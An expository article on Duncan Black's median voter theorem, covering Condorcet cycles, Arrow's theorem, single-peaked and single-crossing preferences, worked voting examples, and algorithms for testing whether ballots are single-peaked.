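# The median voter theorem as a way to combine many people's preferences into one objective

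## The problem of turning many rankings into one objective

The median voter theorem is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into a single decision. The Scottish economist Duncan Black published it in 1948. It applies when people agree on how to line up the options, say from left to right or from cheap to expensive, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The favourite of the person in the middle then wins a majority vote against every other option.

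The median voter theorem matters because majorities can contradict one another without a condition like the one it assumes. Soon after Black's paper, the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other way of combining rankings avoids this problem without unacceptable drawbacks.

### Rankings, majorities and the Condorcet winner

A preference ranking is one person's ordering of the options from best to worst. Someone with the ranking A-B-C prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. The ranking doesn't show whether A is far ahead of B or barely ahead. Arrow thought that measuring how strongly each person feels, even if it were possible, would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) quotes him as writing that it "seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Nothing settles how much one person's gain should count against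 another person's loss.

Theorists usually assume that a person's ranking is complete and transitive. Complete means that the person can compare any two options, either preferring one or considering them equal. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

A pairwise majority vote picks whichever of two options more people prefer. When there are only two options, it is hard to do better. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that always picks one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never makes an option lose because it gained a supporter. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) works through the proof.

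With three or more options, the natural extension is to hold a vote on every pair and look for an option that beats every other. Such an option is called the Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who studied such votes in the eighteenth century. There can be at most one, since two of them would each have to beat the other. The Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago argues that electing the Condorcet winner reflects voters' preferences better, in several respects, than the most common voting methods.

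Grossi's example comes from the Roman Senate. A consul had died, and the senators could not tell whether he had killed himself or his freedmen had killed him. Pliny wanted to acquit the freedmen, another senator wanted to banish them, and a third wanted them put to death. Acquittal had the largest block of first choices, roughly a third of the house, so it would win if each senator voted for his favourite. But banishment was the Condorcet winner, because a strong majority preferred it to acquittal and a strong majority preferred it to death.

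### Condorcet's cycle

Sometimes there is no such option to find. Condorcet showed this in 1785, and three voters are enough:

- Voter 1: A-B-C
- Voter 2: B-C-A
- Voter 3: C-A-B

Each of these rankings is perfectly orderly. The three pairwise votes come out as follows.

| Vote | For the first option | For the second option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Voters 1 and 3 | Voter 2 | A wins, 2 to 1 |
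| B against C | Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | B wins, 2 to 1 |
| C against A | Voters 2 and 3 | Voter 1 | C wins, 2 to 1 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the three voters' preferences form a majority cycle. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but a different pair of voters makes up each majority. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative.

The cycle does not depend on the small number of voters. If 101 people with the same ranking replace each voter, the same cycle appears among 303 voters, by 202 votes to 101 each time. Grossi also cites a theorem, proved by McGarvey in 1953, that every pattern of wins and losses between pairs of options can result from some set of transitive individual rankings. However, cycles need a fairly special arrangement of opinions. If three voters each hold one of the six strict rankings of three options,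 their rankings can combine in 216 ways, and only 12 of those give a cycle.

Even the possibility of a cycle is awkward for anyone who has to act on the group's behalf. Pursuing an objective means choosing an available option that no other available option beats. The usual way to write down an objective is to give every option a score and choose the highest. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C, so no set of scores can reproduce the three majorities above. A complete and transitive ranking of a finite list can always be converted into scores by numbering the options from the bottom up. A group that wants a single objective covering all the options therefore needs a ranking without cycles.

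The economist James Buchanan doubted that a group's ranking should have to be consistent. He objected in 1954 that Arrow had taken a virtue of individuals and applied it to groups without showing that it belongs there. Arrow gave a new defence in the second edition of his book, in 1963, arguing that when a group's ranking is transitive, its choice does not depend on the route it took to get there.

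Charles Plott later made the idea precise, and Condorcet's voters illustrate it. Suppose they choose between A and B, then between B and C, and finally between the two winners. A wins the first contest, B wins the second, and A wins the final. If the first two contests are instead A against C and B against C, then C and B advance, and B wins the final. The voters and their rankings are the same. Only the way of dividing up the options has changed, and it is hard to see why that should affect the result. This seems a good enough answer to Buchanan, at least for a group that must settle on one option and wants to be able to explain its choice.

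### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet had found a fault in one procedure. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, the Victorian mathematician Charles Dodgson and later Black also examined the properties of particular procedures. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Arrow instead wrote down the properties that a procedure ought to have and asked which procedures have them.

A procedure takes a fixed group of people's rankings of a fixed list of options and returns one group ranking. The group ranking must be complete and transitive, but it can include ties. Arrow added four conditions.

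Unrestricted domain requires the procedure to return an answer for every combination of rankings people might hold. There are 13 ways to rank three options if ties are allowed, so three people can hold 2,197 different combinations of rankings. Arrow imposed this condition because people often have to agree on a procedure before they know what anyone will want.

Respect for unanimity, also called the weak Pareto condition, requires the group ranking to put A above B if everyone prefers A to B. Arrow thought one could dispute this only on the basis of "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want".

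Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the group's ranking of A against C to depend only on how each person ranks A against C, not on anyone's opinion of B. A pairwise majority vote meets this condition because a vote between A and C uses only people's rankings of those two options.

The Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it, violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. With Condorcet's three voters, whose rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, every option gets 3 points. Suppose the voters then move only B, changing their rankings to B-A-C, C-A-B and B-C-A. Voter 1 still prefers A to C, and voters 2 and 3 still prefer C to A. But the totals are now 4 for B, 3 for C and 2 for A, so C is no longer tied with A but ahead of it.

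Non-dictatorship, finally, means that there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow proved that, with more than two options, any procedure that accepts every combination of rankings, always returns a transitive group ranking, respects unanimity and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives is a dictatorship. Every non-dictatorial method therefore violates at least one of these conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails to return a transitive ranking when majority preferences form a cycle, while the Borda count always returns one but violates independence.

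Arrow showed that each procedure goes wrong for at least one combination of rankings, not that groups are often deadlocked. His result also covers only procedures that work from rankings alone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how richer inputs, such as grades, offer other ways to avoid the problem. The political scientist William Riker nonetheless concluded in 1982 that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent idea. Others have drawn the milder conclusion that one of Arrow's conditions is too demanding, though they disagree about which one.

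Critics often question the independence condition. In the 2000 American presidential election, it implies that the public's ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush should not depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader. Gerry Mackie objects that Nader was on the ballot, so opinions about him were relevant in any ordinary sense and as easy to observe as opinions about the other two. The best argument for keeping the condition may be that rules that violate it tend to reward voters who misreport their preferences.

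Loosening the demand for a transitive ranking gains little. One could require transitivity for strict preferences but not for ties. Allan Gibbard showed that, if the other conditions stay in place, this gives power to a fixed set of people, the oligarchs. The group prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and any one of them can block a group preference that goes against their own. A dictatorship is the special case with one oligarch.

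### Dictators and median voters

Dictatorship is an easy way to turn many rankings into one. The group's ranking is a copy of one person's, so it is always complete and transitive. It respects unanimity, because any preference everyone shares is also the dictator's, and it respects independence, because the group's ranking of A against C depends only on how the dictator ranks those two. It therefore works as a single objective, but it ignores everyone else, except perhaps to break a tie where the dictator has no preference. The non-dictatorship condition excludes this answer, but it is a weak requirement, because a procedure could satisfy it and still give one person far more influence than the others.

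Under the median voter theorem, the group ends up with one person's favourite option, but that person isn't a dictator because the option wins by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with three bears who must agree on the temperature of a shared pot of porridge. Papa Bear ranks the options hot-warm-cold, Mama Bear cold-warm-hot, and Baby Bear warm-hot-cold. Warm porridge, Baby Bear's favourite, beats each of the others by 2 to 1.

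Suppose now that Mama Bear comes to share Papa Bear's taste for hot porridge. Baby Bear's ranking hasn't changed, but hot porridge now beats warm by 2 to 1. If Baby Bear were a dictator, warm would still win. Warm porridge won before only because Baby Bear's preference lay between the other two. So who the median voter is depends on everyone's preferences.

Arrow's definition of a dictator tests only whether the group always agrees with one person, which does not show that the person has power over the group. The encyclopedia gives the example of a committee of three that includes Zelig, who has no opinions of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. Zelig is always in a majority of at least two, so he meets the definition while leading nobody. A procedure should be checked across the whole range of rankings people might hold, because on a single occasion someone may agree with the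 group about everything without the procedure being undemocratic. Majority voting along a line passes this check as long as, for each person, there is some possible set of rankings in which that person is not the median voter.

### Restricting the rankings

The remaining condition is unrestricted domain, which the median voter theorem drops. Restricting the domain means relying on prior knowledge that certain combinations of rankings will not come up, not forbidding anyone an opinion. Arrow himself defended the condition only for cases where nothing is known about people's tastes in advance, and he noted that economists often assume people care only about their own consumption. Under that assumption, a procedure for dividing a pie doesn't need to handle someone who wants a smaller slice.

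The restriction has to cover enough of the options. Typical proofs of Arrow's result need only three options that people might rank in any order. Even on a long list, three such options can be enough to bring the cycle back.

Black was looking for a way around cycles in majority voting when he arrived at the restriction to single-peaked preferences. According to *Black's Single-Peakedness Condition*, he had rediscovered cycles independently in the 1940s, and the solution came to him as a sudden insight. Vlek's lecture slides, *Duncan Black*, trace the theorem to Black's 1948 paper on committees voting on motions, "On the Rationale of Group Decision-making". Preferences are single-peaked when all the voters share one axis, a left-to-right ordering of the options, and each voter likes options less the further they lie from that voter's peak on either side. With an odd number of voters, pairwise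 majority voting then always gives a transitive ranking with the median voter's peak at the top.

Arrow's 1951 book also discussed this restriction, under which majority voting meets his remaining conditions. But Black and Arrow had rather different aims. In *Arrow's Work and the Normative Theory of Committees*, Black (1991) wrote that a good procedure picks the option that stands highest "on average" in the members' preferences. Since there is more than one kind of average, he accepted that more than one procedure could be good.

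The restriction excludes the rankings of Condorcet's three voters, because they are not single-peaked on any axis. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, suggests confirming this by checking the possible axes one by one, but it is quicker to look at which option each voter ranks last. On an axis with three options, a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle option last, because it is either the peak or lies between the peak and the other end. But voter 1 ranks C last, voter 2 ranks A last and voter 3 ranks B last, so whichever option is in the middle, one of them ranks it last.

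## What the theorem says and why it holds

Black's theorem concerns a committee that has to pick one option from a list. The committee can be of any size. In the passage that *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* reproduces, the members may meet in one room or live all over the country, as the electors of a constituency do. Black did not ask who had put the options forward. He took the list as given and made five assumptions:

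- All the options lie on one axis.
- Every member's preferences are single-peaked on that axis.
- The committee compares options by pairwise majority vote.
- Members vote sincerely, meaning that each votes for whichever of the two options they prefer.
- The number of members is odd.

Under these assumptions, the median peak is the Condorcet winner. It is the middle peak when the members' peaks are listed from left to right, with a shared position listed once for each member who holds it. With n members, it is peak number (n + 1)/2, so with five members it is the third.

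Single-peakedness restricts how a person ranks options on the same side of their peak, but not how they compare options on opposite sides. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if this politician ranked 70% second and 40% third, and single-peakedness rules that out. But the politician could prefer either 10% or 40% to the other, because those rates are on opposite sides of the peak. Two people with the same peak can therefore disagree about other options, as Miller (2014) points out in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*.

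### The proof

The median peak beats any rival option to its left in a majority vote. The median voter prefers the median peak because it is their favourite. Everyone whose peak lies further to the right also prefers it, because both options are to their left and the median peak is closer. These voters number at least (n + 1)/2, which is more than half.

If the rival is to the right, the same argument applies, with the median voter and everyone to the left forming the majority. The median peak therefore beats every other option. Some of the remaining voters may also prefer the median peak to the rival, but their votes aren't needed for a majority.

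### A budget vote

Suppose five committee members are deciding how much to spend on a project, and their peaks are 10, 20, 40, 70 and 100 thousand dollars. The median peak is 40 thousand dollars.

In a vote between 40 and 20, the members with peaks at 40, 70 and 100 vote for 40, and the other two vote for 20. In a vote between 40 and 70, the members at 10, 20 and 40 vote for 40, and the other two vote for 70. So 40 wins both votes by 3 to 2. It also beats 100, because the three members with the lowest peaks all prefer 40. The member at 70 could vote for either without changing the result.

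The mean of the five peaks is 48. It would lose to 40 by 3 to 2, since three members want to spend 40 or less. If the member whose peak is 100 now wants to spend 500, the mean rises to 128, which is higher than the other four members' peaks. The median stays at 40 because that member's peak was already above it.

Moulin notes in *Voting and Social Choice* that the committee needs only each voter's peak to find the winner, and that removing options far from the winner doesn't change the result. If a rule forbids spending less than 15 or more than 80, the member at 10 will favour 15 and the member at 100 will favour 80, but the median is still 40. The Borda count needs every voter's complete ranking, and its result can depend on where the range of options ends.

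### Even numbers and larger majorities

If a sixth member joins with a peak at 60, there are two middle peaks, 40 and 60. A vote between them ties 3 to 3. Every amount from 40 to 60 is unbeaten, but none beats every other amount, so there is no Condorcet winner. There would be one only if the two middle members had the same peak.

Vlek reports that Black's answer was to let the chair decide. If the chair has an ordinary vote and a casting vote for ties, the effect is the same as counting the chair twice. The committee then has seven votes, and the theorem applies again. If the chair is the member at 100, the peaks become 10, 20, 40, 60, 70, 100 and 100, and the winner is 60. If the chair is the member at 10, the winner is 40. The casting vote only lets the chair settle which of the two middle peaks, 40 or 60, wins.

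Miller shows that requiring more than a simple majority also leaves a range of unbeaten options. If the original five members need four votes to change anything, no proposal can defeat an amount between 20 and 70. If they need all five votes, the range runs from 10 to 100. A status quo within the range stays in place even if most of the committee wants to change it.

### The whole majority ranking

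When preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the majority ranking is transitive. So if the committee can't have its first choice, it can always use the ranking to find its next one.

Elkind and colleagues give a short proof by contradiction. Suppose there were a majority cycle among three options, called Left, Middle and Right after their order on the axis. Either Left or Right must beat Middle. If Left does, Right must beat Left to complete the cycle. So one majority prefers Right to Left, and another prefers Left to Middle. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, and that person must rank Right first, Left second and Middle last. But nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle option last, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument works if Right beats Middle. Longer cycles are impossible too, because when every pair of options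 has a winner, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

We can also build the majority ranking by repeatedly finding the median voter's favourite and deleting it from the ballots. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (Calver, Pallan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 211 voters and four candidates. Fifty voters put A first, 51 put B first, 90 put C first and 20 put D first. The median voter, number 106 in the line, favours C, so C comes top. After C is deleted from every ballot, the remaining preferences are still single-peaked, so the theorem applies again, and the median voter's favourite is now B. Deleting B leaves A and D, and A wins, so the majority ranking is C-B-A-D.

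The majority ranking has no cycles, so it can serve as the group's objective. It is also single-peaked on the same axis as the voters' own rankings.

With an even number of voters, the result is weaker. Suppose two voters have the ranking B-A-C and two have C-B-A, which are both single-peaked on the axis A-B-C. A ties with C, and C ties with B, yet all four voters prefer B to A. No scores can make A equal to C and C equal to B while putting B above A. Strict majority preferences are still transitive, so there are no majority cycles, but ties are not. For this reason *May's theorem in one dimension* describes full transitivity with an odd number of people as "a highly specialized property". A chair's casting vote restores full transitivity by making the number of votes odd.

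### Whose ranking is it?

It is tempting to conclude that the majority ranking is simply the median voter's ranking. The two have the same first choice, but they can differ further down. Elkind and colleagues show this with three voters whose preferences are single-peaked on the axis A-B-C-D:

- Voter 1: A-B-C-D
- Voter 2: B-C-D-A
- Voter 3: C-B-A-D

The three voters' peaks are A, B and C, so voter 2 is the median voter and B is the Condorcet winner. Without B, the favourites are A, C and C, so C comes second. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to D, so the majority ranking is B-C-A-D.

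The median voter, however, ranks D above A. If B and C became unavailable, a committee that copied the median voter's ranking would choose D, although two of its three members prefer A. None of the three voters has the ranking B-C-A-D. The voter in the middle when all four options are available may not be in the middle once some are gone.

Reports of people's peaks are enough to find the winner but not the rest of the majority ranking, which depends on how people compare options on opposite sides of their peaks. If the top option will sometimes be unavailable, anyone who wants to use the ranking as an objective has to collect more than peaks or assume more about preferences.

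Rothstein (1991), in *Representative Voter Theorems*, studied when one person's preferences match the majority's in every vote between two options. He found that the median voter's do if preferences satisfy a symmetry condition, "but not in general". In the simplest symmetric case, everyone judges options purely by their distance from their own peak. The majority then prefers whichever of two options is closer to the median peak, because the median voter is always on the same side of the halfway point as a majority. In the budget example, the halfway point between 20 and 70 is 45. The median voter and the members at 10 and 20 all have peaks below 45, so they prefer 20, and it wins.

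The median voter's ranking also matches the majority's when preferences are single-crossing. This means that the voters, rather than the options, can be lined up so that for any two options, support switches from one to the other at most once along the line. Elkind and colleagues give the example of taxes that pay for benefits. If voters are lined up by income and one of them prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, it is reasonable to expect everyone poorer to agree, since they stand to gain more.

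Suppose the middle voter prefers A to B. Support can switch only once along the line of voters, so B cannot have supporters on both sides of the middle voter. Everyone on at least one side therefore also prefers A, and together with the middle voter they form a majority. This holds for every pair of options, so the majority ranking is the middle voter's ranking. Saporiti and Tohmé (2003) note that this result is also called the "second version" of the median voter theorem.

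The three voters above can't be arranged in such a line. With voter 1 in the middle, support switches twice between A and B. With voter 2 in the middle, it switches twice between A and D, and with voter 3 in the middle, between B and C.

Preferences can also be single-crossing without being single-peaked. In an example of Moulin's, eleven people each have a claim of between 10 and 120 on a sum of money larger than their combined claims. They vote on three ways of sharing it: raising every claim by the same percentage, adding the same amount to every claim, or using the surplus to raise the smallest shares. People with large claims prefer the first method, people with small claims prefer the third, and the two people in between prefer the second. These preferences are single-peaked, and the second method wins.

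Now suppose the eleven people are sharing out a debt, so everyone wants the smallest share and every ranking is reversed. Each method is now somebody's last choice, so the preferences are not single-peaked on any axis. But when the people are ordered by the size of their claims, the sixth person's favourite, the equal percentage, still beats both alternatives.

### The median and total distance

Another reason to pick the median, unrelated to voting, is that it has the smallest total distance to everyone's peak. In the budget example, the distances from the median, 40, are 30, 20, 0, 30 and 60, which add up to 140. The distances from the mean, 48, add up to 148.

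The median always gives the smallest total distance from the members' peaks. Raising the budget from 40 to 41 moves it one unit further from three members' peaks and one unit closer to two, so the total goes up by one. Lowering it to 39 also moves it further from three peaks and closer to two. Moving away from the median increases the total as long as the move is away from more people's peaks than it is toward. This remains true even if the highest peak is 500. With an even number of people, every position between the two middle peaks gives the same smallest total, so these are exactly the positions that no majority can beat.

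Moulin uses the example of a town built along a single road, where residents want a facility as close to home as possible. If each resident's loss equals the distance to the facility, the Condorcet winner is also the utilitarian optimum, the location with the smallest total loss. Moulin calls this a "remarkable coincidence", and it depends on how one measures loss. If loss instead grows with the square of the distance, so that being twice as far away is four times as bad, the mean minimizes total loss. In the budget example, the squared distances add up to 5,480 at the mean of 48 and 5,800 at the median of 40.

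The utilitarian argument also assumes that a unit of distance is an equal loss for everyone, a kind of comparison between people that Arrow rejected. Black's theorem doesn't require this assumption. It therefore seems safer to justify the median by the fact that it wins majority votes, and to treat the smallest total distance as an additional advantage where distance is a fair measure of what people lose.

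### What each condition contributes

Some of the theorem's conditions are needed for the proof, while others matter because they give people a reason to accept the result. For example, under majority voting, any two members could swap ballots without changing the outcome. A dictator's ranking would be just as consistent, but it would lack this property.

The proof depends on the restriction to one issue. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's conclusion does not extend to elections where candidates differ in more than one dimension.

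The theorem establishes that the median peak would win any vote it took part in, which is why many models of elections predict that candidates will move towards the centre. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone will put the median peak to a vote, and Miller expects it to win only "in the absence of agenda control". If members are free to make proposals, a majority has a reason to propose the median peak in place of any other status quo, but an agenda setter who prefers something else can leave it off the agenda.

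| Condition | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Single-peaked preferences | Proof: everyone on the far side of the median from a rival prefers the median. Nobody ranks the middle of three options last, so majorities cannot form a cycle. |
| One issue | Proof: all the peaks fall in a single order, so there is a middle one. |
| Pairwise majority voting | Proof: the median voter and everyone on one side are enough to win. Legitimacy: each vote treats the two options alike. |
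| No dictator | Legitimacy: every vote counts equally, and who the median voter is depends on everyone's preferences. |
| No agenda setter | Legitimacy: nobody can keep the median peak off the list of options. |

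## Testing whether preferences are single-peaked

Black assumed that preferences are single-peaked. Testing this assumption requires ballots that show each voter's complete ranking, because voters' first choices alone don't show whether it holds.

### The definition and two equivalent tests

A voter's ranking is single-peaked on an axis if, between any two options on the same side of their favourite, the voter prefers the one closer to the favourite. A group's preferences are single-peaked if every member's ranking is single-peaked on the same axis.

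Elkind and colleagues prove that either of these tests gives the same answer:

- For any three options on the axis, the voter doesn't rank the middle one last of the three.
- For every number k, the voter's k favourite options form an unbroken stretch of the axis.

Suppose a committee member ranks five possible budgets, in thousands of dollars, from best to worst as 40, 20, 100, 70, 10. This ranking fails both tests. The member likes 70 less than both 40 and 100, although it lies between them, and the three favourites (20, 40 and 100) skip 70. Swapping 70 and 100 would make the ranking pass both tests.

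We only need to check sets of three neighbouring options. Suppose B lies between A and C on the axis, a voter ranks B below both, and another option D lies between A and B. If the voter prefers D to B, then they rank B below both D and C. If the voter prefers B to D, then they rank D below both A and B. Either way, the same violation appears over a shorter stretch of the axis, and repeating this step always leads to three neighbours. With ten options, this means checking 8 sets instead of 120.

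Three options can be arranged along an axis in six orders, but reversing an order doesn't change whether preferences are single-peaked. That leaves three axes to test for Condorcet's three voters, and on each one at least one voter's preferences are not single-peaked.

| Axis | Middle option | Voter who ranks it last |
|---|---|---|
| B-A-C | A | Voter 2 (B-C-A) |
| A-B-C | B | Voter 3 (C-A-B) |
| A-C-B | C | Voter 1 (A-B-C) |

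Ballots that allow ties need more care. Black let a voter be indifferent between options on opposite sides of the peak, but not between options on the same side. An example of Peter Fishburn's, given by Elkind and colleagues, shows why this matters. On the axis A-B-C, one voter has the ranking B-A-C, two have C-B-A, and two put A first and are indifferent between B and C. Nobody ranks B, the middle option, below both of the others. Yet the majority results form a cycle, since B beats A by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats B by 2 to 1. If the last two voters preferred B to C, as the definition requires of anyone whose peak is A, B would win.

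### How much the condition rules out

A single-peaked ranking must put one of the two ends of the axis last. Among the remaining options, one of the two ends must come second to last. This leaves two choices at each step until one option remains, so with m options, 2^(m-1) rankings fit a given axis. The total number of rankings, m!, grows much faster. With four options, 8 of the 24 rankings fit. With ten, 512 of 3,628,800 do, or about one in 7,000.

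Single-peakedness is a strict condition, but people don't rank options at random, so it can still hold if they care about where the options fall on the axis. Conitzer (2009), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, considers it more plausible for budgets than for elections. Budgets have a definite order, whereas the left-right spectrum only approximates what voters disagree about. Some voters may also care how likeable a candidate is. But if an election has one clear candidate on the left, one in the centre and one on the right, the condition only requires that nobody ranks the centrist last.

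### Finding an axis

The axis is obvious when the options are amounts of money, so each ballot can be tested separately. For candidates or policies, someone has to find an axis that fits every ballot. Trying every order quickly becomes impractical as the number of options grows, since ten options have 1,814,400 possible axes, not counting mirror images.

John Bartholdi and Michael Trick published the first efficient test in 1986. When preferences are single-peaked, each voter's top options, however many are counted, sit side by side in the shared order. Bartholdi and Trick used a table with one column for each option and, for each voter, a row marking the favourite, a row marking the top two, and so on. The preferences are single-peaked exactly when the columns can be rearranged so that no row has a gap between its marks, and a fast algorithm for checking this already existed. With Condorcet's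 voters, the top-two rows mark A and B, B and C, and C and A, so one of these rows has a gap whichever option goes in the middle.

Later methods build the axis directly, from the outside in. Elkind and colleagues demonstrate this with three voters:

- Voter 1: E-D-B-C-A
- Voter 2: E-D-C-B-A
- Voter 3: D-E-C-A-B

1. Find the options that somebody ranks last. These are A and B, so they must be the ends of the axis.
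2. Remove A and B from the ballots. Everyone now ranks C last, so C must go next to A or next to B. Voter 1 prefers both E and B to C. If C were next to B, it would lie between E and B, and voter 1 would rank the middle of three options last. So C goes next to A.
3. Place D and E in the remaining two positions. Either order works, giving the axes A-C-D-E-B and A-C-E-D-B.

The order of D and E doesn't matter because every voter prefers both of them to everything else. Reversing any block that all voters put at the top of their ballots gives another valid axis, and these reversals produce every valid axis.

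If the method gets stuck, no axis exists. This happens if three of the remaining options each come last on some ballot, if two options both need the same position, or if one option would have to be on both sides. The running time is proportional to the number of voters times the number of options, which is about as long as it takes to read the ballots. The running time of Bartholdi and Trick's method has an extra factor of the number of options.

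When no axis exists, a small part of the ballots is enough to prove it. Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer showed in 2011 that there are only two possible obstacles. The first is three voters who each rank a different one of the same three options last, as Condorcet's voters do. The second needs only two voters and four options, for example the rankings D-A-B-C and D-C-B-A. A and C must be the ends of the axis and D must be next to both, which leaves no room for B between them. This obstacle can be harmless, as it is here, because both voters rank D first.

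Finding an axis doesn't show that the voters think in terms of it. Any two rankings of three options fit some axis, because at most two different options can come last. The evidence is much stronger if many voters fit an axis that someone wrote down before seeing their ballots.

### Learning a ranking from a few questions

Knowing the axis also makes rankings easier to collect. You can ask which end of the axis the person likes less, put that option in the lowest open place in the ranking, remove it from the axis, and repeat. This takes m - 1 questions for m options, so ten options take nine questions. No method can guarantee fewer, because there are 512 possible rankings and each answer can at best halve the number that remain.

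Conitzer's method first finds a person's peak. If the options are budgets from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, a person who prefers 60 to 50 must have a peak of 60 or more, so one question rules out half the options. Finding the peak takes at most four questions. The second choice must be next to the peak, and each later choice must be next to the block of options already ranked, so one question settles each position. The whole ranking takes at most 12 questions.

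If the axis is unknown, another voter's complete ranking can partly replace it. An option lies between two voters' peaks exactly when each voter prefers it to the other's peak. The two voters must also rank the options between their peaks in opposite orders. Conitzer uses facts like these to learn a second voter's ranking with at most 4m - 6 questions.

| What is known beforehand | Questions for 10 options | Questions for 100 options |
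|---|---|---|
| Nothing | At least 22 in the worst case | At least 525 in the worst case |
| Another voter's ranking, but not the axis | At most 34 | At most 394 |
| The axis | 9 | 99 |
| The axis, when only the peak is needed | At most 4 | At most 7 |

With ten options, the other voter's ranking isn't worth using, because ordinary sorting needs at most 25 questions. The ranking becomes useful once there are several dozen options.

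Conitzer's method can learn a person's ranking of ten options with at most eight questions if the person ranks options purely by distance and the distances are known. But he warns that even budget preferences may not depend purely on distance. Someone who wants as much spending as possible up to a limit of 500, but nothing above it, will rank 0 ahead of 501. This ranking is still single-peaked, with its peak at 500, even though 501 is much closer to the peak than 0 is.

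### Voters with two peaks

On some decisions, a person can rationally prefer either extreme to a half measure. A resident might want a tram line that reaches the railway station or no tram line at all, because a line that stops halfway would cost a lot and be of little use. A parent might want well-funded public schools but, if the funding were mediocre, would pay for a private school and then prefer the lowest taxes.

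One such voter can be enough to create a majority cycle. In Prajapati (2025), in *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory*, three voters choose how much to spend on a public good:

- Smith: low-medium-high
- Jones: medium-high-low
- Fudd: high-low-medium

Fudd's preferences have two peaks because he likes medium spending less than low or high. The three rankings are the same as Condorcet's, with low, medium and high in place of A, B and C, so they produce the same cycle. If Fudd preferred medium to low, medium would win.

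But whether Fudd causes a cycle depends on the other voters. Suppose Jones changes to high-medium-low and Fudd's ranking stays the same. High now beats both alternatives by 2 to 1, and low beats medium, so there is no cycle and the majority ranking is high-low-medium, the same as Fudd's. Still, no axis makes all three rankings single-peaked, because each option is somebody's last choice.

Cycles are also impossible if everyone's ranking is a single-peaked one turned upside down. This can happen when a town has to put a polluting factory somewhere along a road and everyone wants it as far from their home as possible. Reversing every ballot reverses every majority, which can't create a cycle. With an odd number of voters, the winner is one end of the road.

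### Other conditions that prevent cycles

Ballots that fail the single-peaked test may still be worth testing for single-crossing, since neither condition implies the other. Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can be lined up so that, for each pair of options, support switches from one option to the other at most once along the line. The harmless version of Fudd's case meets this condition. With the voters in the order Smith, Fudd, Jones, support switches once for each pair, and Fudd is in the middle.

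Elkind and colleagues describe a simple way to test whether preferences are single-crossing. They place one voter at the end of a line and order the others by the number of pairs of options on which they disagree with that voter. If the preferred option in any pair switches more than once along the line, they try again with a different voter at the end. If no voter works, the preferences are not single-crossing.

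In 1966, Amartya Sen proposed a more general condition called value restriction. It requires that any three options include one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. Single-peaked preferences satisfy it because nobody ranks the middle option last, and the factory preferences also satisfy it, since nobody ranks the middle option first.

In another of the survey's examples, a city is choosing a site on Main Street and a design for a library. Suppose there are two designs for the east end and one for the west end, and everyone cares more about the site than the design. Nobody will then rank the western library second, between the two eastern ones, so opinions about the designs can differ in any way without causing a cycle.

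Value restriction prevents majority cycles because a cycle needs all three of Condorcet's rankings. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The first two majorities share at least one voter, who must have the ranking A-B-C. By the same argument, another voter has B-C-A and a third has C-A-B. Among these three voters, every option comes first, second and last once, which value restriction forbids.

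Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik showed in 1969 that no restriction on individual rankings looser than value restriction can rule out cycles. If voters may hold any ranking from a permitted list, and the list violates value restriction, then any odd number of voters from three upward could produce a cycle. A particular group may still avoid one. If five voters have the ranking C-A-B, one has A-B-C and one has B-C-A, there is no cycle because the five win every pairwise vote.

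The table gives the largest number of different rankings that a group can hold under each condition.

| Options | All rankings | Single-peaked | Single-crossing | Value-restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 11 | 20 |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 16 | 45 |

Even value restriction allows at most 45 of the 720 rankings of six options, so any guarantee against cycles that doesn't depend on how many people hold each ranking has to exclude most rankings. Value restriction also doesn't provide an axis on which to find a median peak, so finding the winner requires knowing how voters compare pairs of options, while under single-peakedness the axis and the voters' favourites are enough.

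### Preferences that are nearly single-peaked

Large sets of real ballots seldom pass the test exactly, so it helps to measure how far they are from passing. If the axis is known, we can count the voters who don't fit it. If it isn't, finding the smallest number of voters to remove is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large case. But a fast method can find a set of voters to remove that is at most twice as large as necessary.

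Finding the fewest options to remove is easier, and fast methods exist for it. Sometimes removing a single option is enough. Elkind and colleagues imagine voters who reject a tax rate of 20% on principle because it is the status quo, although their views on every other rate are single-peaked. In the library example, one could instead treat all the designs for one site as a single option and test whether preferences over the sites are single-peaked.

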